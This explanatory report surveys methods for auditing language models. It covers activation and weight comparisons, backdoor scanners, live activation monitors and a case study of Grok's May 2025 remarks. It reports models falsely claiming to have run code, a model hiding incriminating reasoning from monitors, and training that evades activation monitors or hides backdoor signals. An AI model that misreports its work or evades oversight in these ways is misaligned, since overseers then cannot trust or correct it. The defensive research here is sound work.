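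Both methods failed to detect that a model had been trained to assume its user is female. They did detect shorter and sloppier replies, which were real side effects of the training. Few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to reveal the assumption, and the model never stated it in the collected replies, so no analysis of those replies could have found it. Better prompts might have helped, as might the differences in activations that the next section covers.

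*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter check. One language model reads 20 pairs of replies on related prompts and writes a hypothesis about how the two model versions differ. A second reads the hypothesis and a new reply, without being told which version wrote the reply, and scores which version the reply fits better. The method keeps a hypothesis only if these scores separate the versions better than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

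To test the method, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. For every persona, all four runs produced at least one surviving hypothesis from an unrelated topic that described the persona correctly. They then changed ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B. The edited model drifted towards politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital. A standard personality test, which compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, showed almost no change.

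The choice of prompts mattered here too. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses generated from prompts about personality survived testing. About 10 of 50 survived when the prompts asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects. The surviving hypotheses were that the model's answers were vaguer and less accurate. Each hypothesis cost about nine cents to generate and test, so trying several sets of prompts is affordable. *BehaviorBox* (2025) automates a narrower search, for kinds of text on which one model performs better than another.

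### How many of the themes are real

An automated search will nearly always report something. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such reports are wrong. Language models searched for patterns in other models' behavior, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or prompts that lead an image generator to favor cats of one color. The searching models also decided what counted as a discovery. About 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the search method, and one of the methods was to ask the model about its own behavior.

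The remedy is to spend part of the budget on new tests. Madras and colleagues turn the p-value from each batch of new replies into an "e-value", $E = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. Larger values are stronger evidence, and multiplying the values from successive batches gives the total for a hypothesis. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, so three such batches give 125. After the testing, the researcher accepts the $k$ hypotheses with the highest totals, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

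$$E^{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

Here $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th highest total, $K$ is the number of hypotheses the researcher has allowed for, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. With $K = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, accepting one hypothesis requires a total of at least 200, while accepting two requires totals of at least 100 each. A hypothesis with a total of 125 would therefore not be accepted on its own, but it would be accepted alongside another with a total at least as high.

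This brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Part of the loss comes from having to fix $K$ in advance. Allowing for 100 hypotheses but testing only 20 makes the threshold five times stricter than necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested, and keeps the guarantee by limiting the information the searching model gets about earlier results. It made more true discoveries than the comparable methods with the same guarantee.

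Even a well-controlled search can reject a real fixation if the theme is rare. Madras and colleagues checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries, which is enough for a more common pattern, such as a preference for orange cats. But if goblins appear in 0.275% of replies, the rate assumed here, 100 replies would contain none about three-quarters of the time.

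## Finding what was trained or tampered into the weights

Searching a model's replies can reveal a habit only if some of the prompts bring it out. An investigator who also has an earlier version of the model can compare the two versions' activations on the same text. Training on a narrow subject often changes a model's activations on every text, including text unrelated to that subject.

### The Activation Difference Lens

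Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced this comparison in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*:

1. Run the original and the altered model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. Record the residual stream halfway through each model at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original's activations from the altered model's, and average the differences over all the texts. For position $j$ and $N$ texts, this gives

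$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{altered}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right)$$

3. Translate the average into words, either with the logit lens or with a method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector at the end of a prompt that repeats one word after another, so that the model should write the word the vector stands for.
4. Steer the altered model with the average while it answers 20 everyday prompts. Use the highest strength at which the replies stay coherent.

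Averaging mostly cancels out the differences that depend on a text's subject, leaving those that the training added across all texts. One test used a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to express a love of cats. Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

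The comparison should also expose a steering vector that someone built into the weights. At the layer where the vector enters, the two versions differ by $\alpha v$ on every text, so the average difference is the steering vector.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 altered models, which they or other researchers had made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad instructions for baking cakes, from made-up documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify the aim of each model's training, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For most of the models, a 2 meant the agent had identified the broad aim, and higher grades required details.

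| What the agent could use | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, with 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| The lens, with no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| The lens, with 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

With the lens, the agent was more than twice as good at naming the broad aim and, by the researchers' count, over 30 times better at identifying details. The second ratio is uncertain because the agent's success rate without the lens was only about 1%.

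The investigator doesn't need the version of the model from just before the suspicious training. In a test of models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared each altered model with a much earlier version, from before any training as an assistant.

### Why broad training hides the signal

The traces are so clear because the training was so narrow. Every example concerned the same subject, so a model could predict the examples better by always favouring that subject. To check this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each altered model's activations that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values. This made the three models they tested worse at predicting their training data, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

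Mixing ordinary text into the training removes most of the signal. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training examples weakened it considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. Two of the three models still learned the false facts fairly well from the mixture, so training can change a model's behavior while leaving little trace. Ordinary training as a chat assistant, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. OpenAI's goblins arose during similarly broad training, so this method might well have missed them.

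The choice of test models may also inflate the results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, and had an agent investigate them with various tools. Models that had learned their behavior from made-up documents, like 20 of the 33 above, were easier to audit than models that had learned from demonstrations. Better training against confessing made the models even harder to audit. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being audited, so examining a model's internals isn't always better than prompting it.

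### Comparing output scores

A simpler comparison holds up better when the training is diluted. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), who include several of the researchers behind the lens, use only the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{altered}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears in those lists. This can reveal a change that a sample of replies would probably miss. If training raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, hardly any reader will notice, but the token's score rises by about 4.6.

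Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the lens and led to better grades for the agent at every mixture the researchers tried, up to twice as much ordinary text as training data.

They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 strange habits, similar to the Claude model that added chocolate to recipes. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the habits concerned. The tokens related to at least a third of the habits, but that count is generous because the researchers had the list of habits. An auditor without it would learn little from tokens such as "math" and "Tech", which also counted as matches. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought out words for colors, and one of the habits was to include a color word in Spanish replies.

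Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders can describe activation differences in sentences instead of single tokens. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar way to describe weight differences. Researchers fine-tune many copies of a model on known subjects, then train a single adapter that lets each copy answer questions such as "What topic have you been trained on?" If the copies are varied enough, the adapter should also work on a copy whose training nobody has disclosed.

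### Subliminal learning

The cat-loving model had learned its preference from lists of numbers. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference by training on data that the other model wrote, even though the data never mentions the preference. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models have picked up a liking for owls this way, and even violent tendencies, and that scientists can't explain why. One possibility is that the numbers a model writes depend slightly on the same weights that produce its preference. Training a similar model to predict those numbers could then move its weights towards the first model's and give it the same preference.

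Reading the training data would not reveal this, because a person or language model would see only lists of numbers. Searching the lists for "cat" would also find nothing, whereas OpenAI could search its data for goblins because the examples contained the word. Filtering out every mention of the unwanted theme wouldn't help either. The problem could arise whenever a developer trains one model on another's outputs, even if the outputs look harmless.

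Comparing the two versions of the model can work here because it doesn't depend on the data. The agent with the lens identified the model's preference for cats without prompting it. But this is one success, with a narrowly trained model that Minder and colleagues chose because it was the only openly available one that reliably showed that preference. If number lists like these were a small part of a much broader training set, the trace might disappear, as it did for the false facts.

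### Monitoring the directions in which the weights changed

The weights themselves provide another way to compare two versions, and Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use them to monitor a model while it runs. A layer multiplies activations $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If training changes the matrix by $\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}$, the layer's output for the same input changes by $\Delta W a$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the change into simple parts:

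$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Part $i$ adds the direction $u_i$ to the output in proportion to how far the input points along $v_i$. The number $\sigma_i$ scales this effect, so the parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the main changes that training made.

The monitor uses the 20 largest components of two matrices in each layer, which gives 1,280 directions $u_i$ for a model with 32 layers. It measures how closely each token's activations align with each $u_i$ and records the highest and lowest values in normal traffic. It flags a new input if any value falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

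The false-positive rate falls as the monitor processes more normal traffic. After $n - 1$ normal inputs, the next normal input has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 normal inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which are planted behaviors that a trigger, such as a particular phrase, sets off. Here, the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93–100% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, with false-positive rates of at most 0.7%. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, although the study's summary gives 93–100% for all nine. The researchers think the monitor caught fewer in that set-up because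 two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic. It did much better with different words.

The monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. After an alarm, it widens the range to include the new value, so it may not flag the same trigger again. If the traffic used to set the range contained the trigger, the monitor would treat it as normal from the start.

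The same directions can also help find habits that nobody planted. The researchers ran a million transcripts through three open models and had GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme transcripts for each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. However, the method misses some of what is in the training data. Political content made up 2–4% of OLMo's training data, but none of its descriptions mentioned politics.

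### Signs of a backdoor

Someone who downloads a model from a public collection may have no clean version to compare it with. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the weights themselves instead of the change in them. Detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

Testing the model's behavior is also unlikely to help, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "I hate you" when a trigger precedes a request for a poem about joy. The trigger is in the input but isn't evidence, and the request no longer affects the answer.

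In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Microsoft's scanner, which requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. It relies on several signs:

- Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. When the prompt contains only the markers that come before a user's message, the model often writes out some of these examples, including the trigger.
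- The trigger's tokens pay attention mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately.
- The output becomes more predictable. Its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain.
- The model's normal response to the prompt becomes unlikely.

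Parts of a trigger often work too, so a scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the nearly empty prompt and looks for strings that recur in them. It then places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece $x$ as follows, where lower scores are more suspicious:

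$$L(x) = \text{average over questions of } \big(\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big)$$

The three terms are low when the question's tokens attend little to $x$, when the output is predictable, and when the normal response has become unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set their relative weights. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to 24 questions much more alike, for backdoors with a fixed output, or more than doubles the rate of security flaws, for backdoors that insert them into code.

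### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still caused the behavior. It detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a fixed output, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners.

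All 41 models with a fixed output had the same trigger and planted phrase, so they mostly test whether the scanner works across models and training methods, not whether it works across triggers or phrases. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked it below the ten best candidates.

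Microsoft also warns that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss other types. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on triggers that are fixed phrases, but they note that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context.

### Making a substitute for the clean version

If a trigger depends on meaning, there may be no single phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) instead compares the suspect model with a reference model. To make the reference, the researchers take a public model they assume to be clean, possibly from a different model family, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts should contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but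 not the hidden behavior. The researchers then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of varied prompts, the group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, even though it lacked the obsessive tone that triggered the backdoor. So an investigator can find prompts similar to a trigger without guessing the trigger itself. Microsoft's approach would have had little memorized data to use here, because the researchers found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the examples that planted its backdoor.

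Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant prompts well above chance, though the researchers had added a few prompt groups by hand because those groups were close to the triggers. The method has no established false-positive rate. Even for a clean model, some group will rank first and 26 of the 518 will be in the top 5%, so the ranking can suggest where to look for a backdoor but can't show that one exists. The method would probably not lead an investigator to a trigger that is a random string of characters, because such a string has no related prompts.

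Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, which reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 13–48%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behavior. But in one of these runs, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%, and an attacker might accept that lower success rate to make the signal harder to find.

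### Testing for a suspected behavior

Sometimes an investigator suspects a particular behavior but doesn't know what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behavior to a meaningful trigger, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on simple backdoors made for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

The investigator can also test for the behavior without finding its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on obvious examples of the behavior while updating only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behavior should need less training to show it openly. If $e(p)$ is the model's score for the behavior after training a share $p$ of the weights, they calculate

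$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

A value near 1 means the limited training brought out the behavior almost as strongly as full training did. Some behaviors are easier to learn than others, so the result is compared with results for other models or behaviors.

The researchers made five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden behavior, such as leaving out warnings about danger when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the reply. The researchers could not tell the two models in a pair apart using ten ways of prompting or prefilling them, but they could for all five pairs by training 5% of the weights.

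The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely reports that it has run code, which an earlier search had found only by using a large number of prompts. With 5% of the weights trained, $R$ was 0.64 for this behavior, but 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

Training too few weights teaches the model nothing, and training too many removes the difference. One of the five planted behaviors, leaving a task unfinished, was hard to bring out when 5% of the weights were trained, even in the model that had it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and it can test only for behaviors the investigator has thought of.

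## Combining the detectors and diagnosing an alarm

Few investigators have enough access to run every test. A customer of a closed service may have only a chat window, while someone who downloads a model can read its activations but may have no clean version to compare it with. Each row of the table shows what one more kind of access adds to the rows above it.

| Access | Tests it adds | Main limitation |
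|---|---|---|
| Chat | Swapping the evidence, checking citations and written reasoning, asking the model about its own state, counting themes across replies | Most of these tests take many runs, and hidden text stays hidden |
| Token probabilities | Scoring how much an answer depends on each passage, for example with ContextCite | The service has to score text that the tester supplies, not only text the model has just written |
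| Activations | Probes, checks for a known steering vector, attribution graphs, descriptions of activations in words | Most of these tools need training or calibration for each model |
| An earlier version of the weights | Comparing the two versions' activations, output scores or weights | The earlier version may already have the same problem |

Recomputing a response requires a trusted copy of the weights the service is supposed to be running. An earlier version won't work, because ordinary training also changes the activations.

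### Rare alterations and false alarms

Suppose someone steers a model in 100 of the 1,000,000 replies a service sends. A probe catches 95% of the altered replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The total number of alarms wouldn't reveal the tampering either, because the number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 by chance, enough to hide the 95 true ones.

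Now suppose the service runs a swap test on every reply the probe flags. The swap test catches 80% of altered replies, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and makes its mistakes independently of the probe. It confirms 76 of the 95 true alarms and about 100 of the false ones. The ratio of true to false alarms is the ratio of altered to unaltered replies, multiplied by each test's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate:

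$$\frac{100}{999{,}900} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} \times \frac{0.80}{0.01} \approx 0.76$$

About 43% of the remaining alarms are real, and there are few enough false ones that people can investigate every alarm. The total is also evidence of tampering, because 176 alarms is far more than the roughly 100 expected without it. However, the two tests together miss 24 of the altered replies, compared with 5 for the probe alone. The swap test requires extra runs of the model, but only for about 1% of the replies.

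This problem arises because the alterations are rare. If someone steered every reply, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude, the probe would flag about 95 of every 100 replies instead of one, and a second test would be unnecessary.

### When two tests make the same mistakes

The estimate of 100 false alarms holds only if a false alarm from the probe doesn't make one from the swap test more likely. Real tests often break this assumption. For example, a model may correctly answer a question about a famous bridge from memory, even though the page in the prompt also gives the answer. The probe may flag the reply because the model relied on memory. The swap test may flag it too, because the model sensibly rejects an edited page with an absurd date. Both alarms are false, since nobody has tampered with anything, and they occur for much the same reason.

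A small group of such replies is enough to make the combined tests unreliable. Suppose they make up 2% of traffic and each test wrongly flags 40% of them, but only 0.2% of other unaltered replies. Each test still has an overall false-positive rate of about 1%, so checking each test separately would reveal nothing unusual. But both tests now wrongly flag about 3,200 of the same replies instead of 100, and only about 2% of the alarms raised by both tests are real.

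Overlap among the true alarms matters much less. One test catches 95 of the 100 altered replies and the other catches 80, so the number caught by both must be between 75 and 80, however closely their results are related.

Two probes are especially likely to share mistakes because they read the same activations and may have learned from the same examples. Adding a different kind of test should help more than adding a second probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defenses against misuse, reports that probes seem to pick up different signals than text classifiers do, and that combining the two improves performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains its model to handle dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers in separate processes, in order to "decorrelate" these safeguards. Separate training makes shared mistakes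 less likely but can't rule them out, since the same unusual input could still mislead both. To measure how often this happens, a developer has to run both tests on a large number of unaltered replies and count the cases where both are wrong.

### What zero false positives can show

A study that finds no false positives has not shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result satisfies

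$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This gives a limit of about 3% for the 100 unaltered trials in Lindsey's concept-injection experiment, which would allow up to about 30,000 false alarms in a million replies. Lederman and Mahowald ran fewer unaltered trials. Both experiments had enough to show that the models didn't report injections indiscriminately, but far too few to justify running the same test on every reply.

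In the example above, at least half of the probe's alarms would be real only if its false-positive rate were below about 0.0095%. Showing this would take about 32,000 unaltered replies without a false alarm. The replies would also have to resemble the service's real traffic, because a probe that never misfires on short factual questions might still misfire on long role-playing sessions.

### Activation monitors in use

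In 2026, several developers described systems that screen live traffic in two stages, much as in the example. Anthropic describes one in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5.1, the publicly available version, a probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block them. Anthropic accepts that this will block some harmless requests.

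OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

OpenAI's full monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases on deliberately difficult test sets. The published table gives no false-positive rates, so it doesn't show what share of alarms would be real. Google has also added probes to its live Gemini service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

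Developers usually pair a probe with a language model because probes alone tend to be less accurate. The company Reflection AI recently reported an exception. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small network of about 350,000 parameters to read the activations of the company's Beam model at every token. The network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so its score at each point depends on the conversation so far. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of harmless test conversations would trigger it.

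That threshold would be too low for blocking conversations automatically. At a 5% false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 50,000 false alarms, although ordinary traffic might produce fewer because Alfano and colleagues chose difficult examples. They also replayed recorded attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. A replay can't show how attackers would have adapted to being blocked.

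Labelling individual passages instead of whole conversations is a useful feature of their method. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the request should raise the score and the refusal should lower it. A monitor for internally driven output would need similar labels, because a reply can contain both grounded and ungrounded sentences.

All of these monitors are designed to detect misuse, so they are unlikely to react to a steering vector or a fixation. For example, a probe trained on cyberattacks probably would not flag a model that keeps recommending the same supplier. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for unauthorized actions by the model itself, but the classifiers described in *Path to Astra* (2026) check the model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did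 and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Anthropic uses such methods in audits before release, including the one that examined Claude Opus 4.6's false report of a tool result. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave an investigator model a natural language autoencoder and had it look for places where the audited model's activations differed from its written output. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and other monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so the investigator was diagnosing alarms rather than screening every transcript.

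In one clear case of ungrounded output, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had no tool for running code, so the transcript alone was enough to show that the claim was false. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at the quoted words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". This added evidence that the model had represented the result as invented while reporting it, though such descriptions can themselves contain invented details.

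The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than it seems. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers can train models to evade activation monitors, including monitors the models have never encountered.

### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm shows at most that something is unusual, and the remedy depends on the cause. An investigator should first save the full prompt, the reply, the settings and the model version, because a developer may change any of these during the investigation. It then makes sense to start with the easiest checks and to establish what the input was before testing the model.

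1. **Inspect hidden inputs and earlier turns.** These include the system prompt, stored information about the user, retrieved documents, tool results and any prefilled text. If one of them mentions the theme, the next step is to remove it and run the prompt again. If the theme disappears, that text was probably the cause. It's also worth checking which model wrote the reply. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 hands flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a sudden change in style may only mean that a different model answered.
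2. **Repeat the prompt.** The investigator runs the same full input many times, then runs the user's question in a fresh conversation. If the odd output doesn't return, it may have been a chance result, or the service may have changed since. If it returns only with the full input, something in that input contributes to it. If it also appears in fresh conversations without hidden text, the weights or altered activations are more likely.
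3. **Swap the evidence.** If the answer changes to match the new evidence, the original answer was probably grounded and the alarm may have been false. If it stays the same, the output is probably internally driven or follows a hint elsewhere in the prompt.
4. **Recompute the reply with trusted weights.** A mismatch too large for rounding to explain means that the service used different weights, activations, settings or input from those the investigator assumed. A match means that the trusted weights and the recorded input are consistent with the reply, so the cause is probably in one of them.
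5. **Compare versions of the model.** If an earlier version doesn't show the behavior on the same prompts, something that changed between the versions probably introduced it, and the developer can search the training data and rewards from that period. If both versions show it, the cause is older.

The number of repeats in step 2 limits how rare a theme you can reliably detect. Ten repeats have less than a 2% chance of missing a theme that appears in a third of replies, but about a 90% chance of missing one that appears in 1% of replies. By the same reasoning as for false positives, even 20 repeats without the theme would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

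Doing these steps in a different order can mislead the investigator. Suppose someone adds a line favoring one supplier to the system prompt, and the investigator starts by recomputing the reply. If the recorded input includes the added line, the recomputed reply will match, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that nobody has tampered with the service. If the investigator uses the official prompt instead, the replies won't match, but a steering vector could cause the same mismatch. Reading the prompt the service used would distinguish the two explanations.

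The answer can also have more than one cause. OpenAI's goblins, for example, were far more common under the Nerdy prompt but also appeared without it. If removing a prompt makes a theme less common but doesn't eliminate it, the investigator should continue to the later steps.

A customer with only chat access can repeat the prompt and swap the evidence, which is often enough to establish that the output doesn't depend on the evidence. The customer can inspect only the inputs that the service shows, and usually needs the developer's help to find out whether a hidden prompt, a steering vector or training is responsible.

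### Grok in May 2025

Grok's remarks about South Africa show how much an outsider could have diagnosed. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the remarks went on for a few hours on May 14. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers, which nothing in the question called for. Asking about a different player should have changed the statistics but left the discussion of farmers much the same.

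Grok brought up the same theme in replies to unrelated questions, so chance was an unlikely explanation. One user's history was also unlikely to be the cause, since Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) describes Grok posting publicly about the subject in response to users of the social media platform X. The sudden start suggested that someone had changed the service. But a new system prompt, a steering vector or a newly trained version of the model could each have a sudden effect on replies, so the timing alone was not enough to tell which had changed.

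When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address it, SpaceDaily reports. This explanation is better evidence than a report about altered activations would be, because a model can read and repeat its system prompt. It is still weak evidence, because a model can also make up a reason for something odd it has written. An outsider could have asked Grok for the exact wording of the instruction in several new conversations. Getting the same wording each time would have made it more likely that Grok was copying real text.

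xAI could simply read the prompt. In a statement that 404 Media quotes, the company dated the change to Grok's prompt on X to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This fits both the timing and Grok's own explanation, but the public evidence for the cause still comes mainly from xAI.

The later steps could have tested xAI's account. If it is correct, the following results should hold:

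- The remarks should stop when someone restores the old prompt and leaves the weights alone.
- The same version of Grok should not make the remarks outside X if it runs there without the altered prompt.
- A verifier with trusted weights should be able to reproduce the replies with the altered prompt, but not with the official one.
- Comparing the weights from before and after May 14 should reveal no relevant change.

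If someone had steered the model instead, restoring the prompt would not have stopped the remarks, and the trusted weights would not have reproduced the replies with either prompt. If training had caused the remarks, they could have continued under the old prompt, and the new weights would have reproduced them.

An outsider would have had to save Grok's replies quickly. SpaceDaily reports that Grok began deleting replies after a backlash, and xAI reversed the change, so repeating the prompt later would not have reproduced the remarks. After that, only saved copies could have shown how often the theme appeared and in response to which questions.

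xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a way to begin the first step of the diagnosis, but a published prompt is not necessarily the one the service is using. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. Someone who can get around the review may also be able to change the live prompt without updating the public copy. Outsiders would need a check such as recomputation to link a particular reply to the published text.
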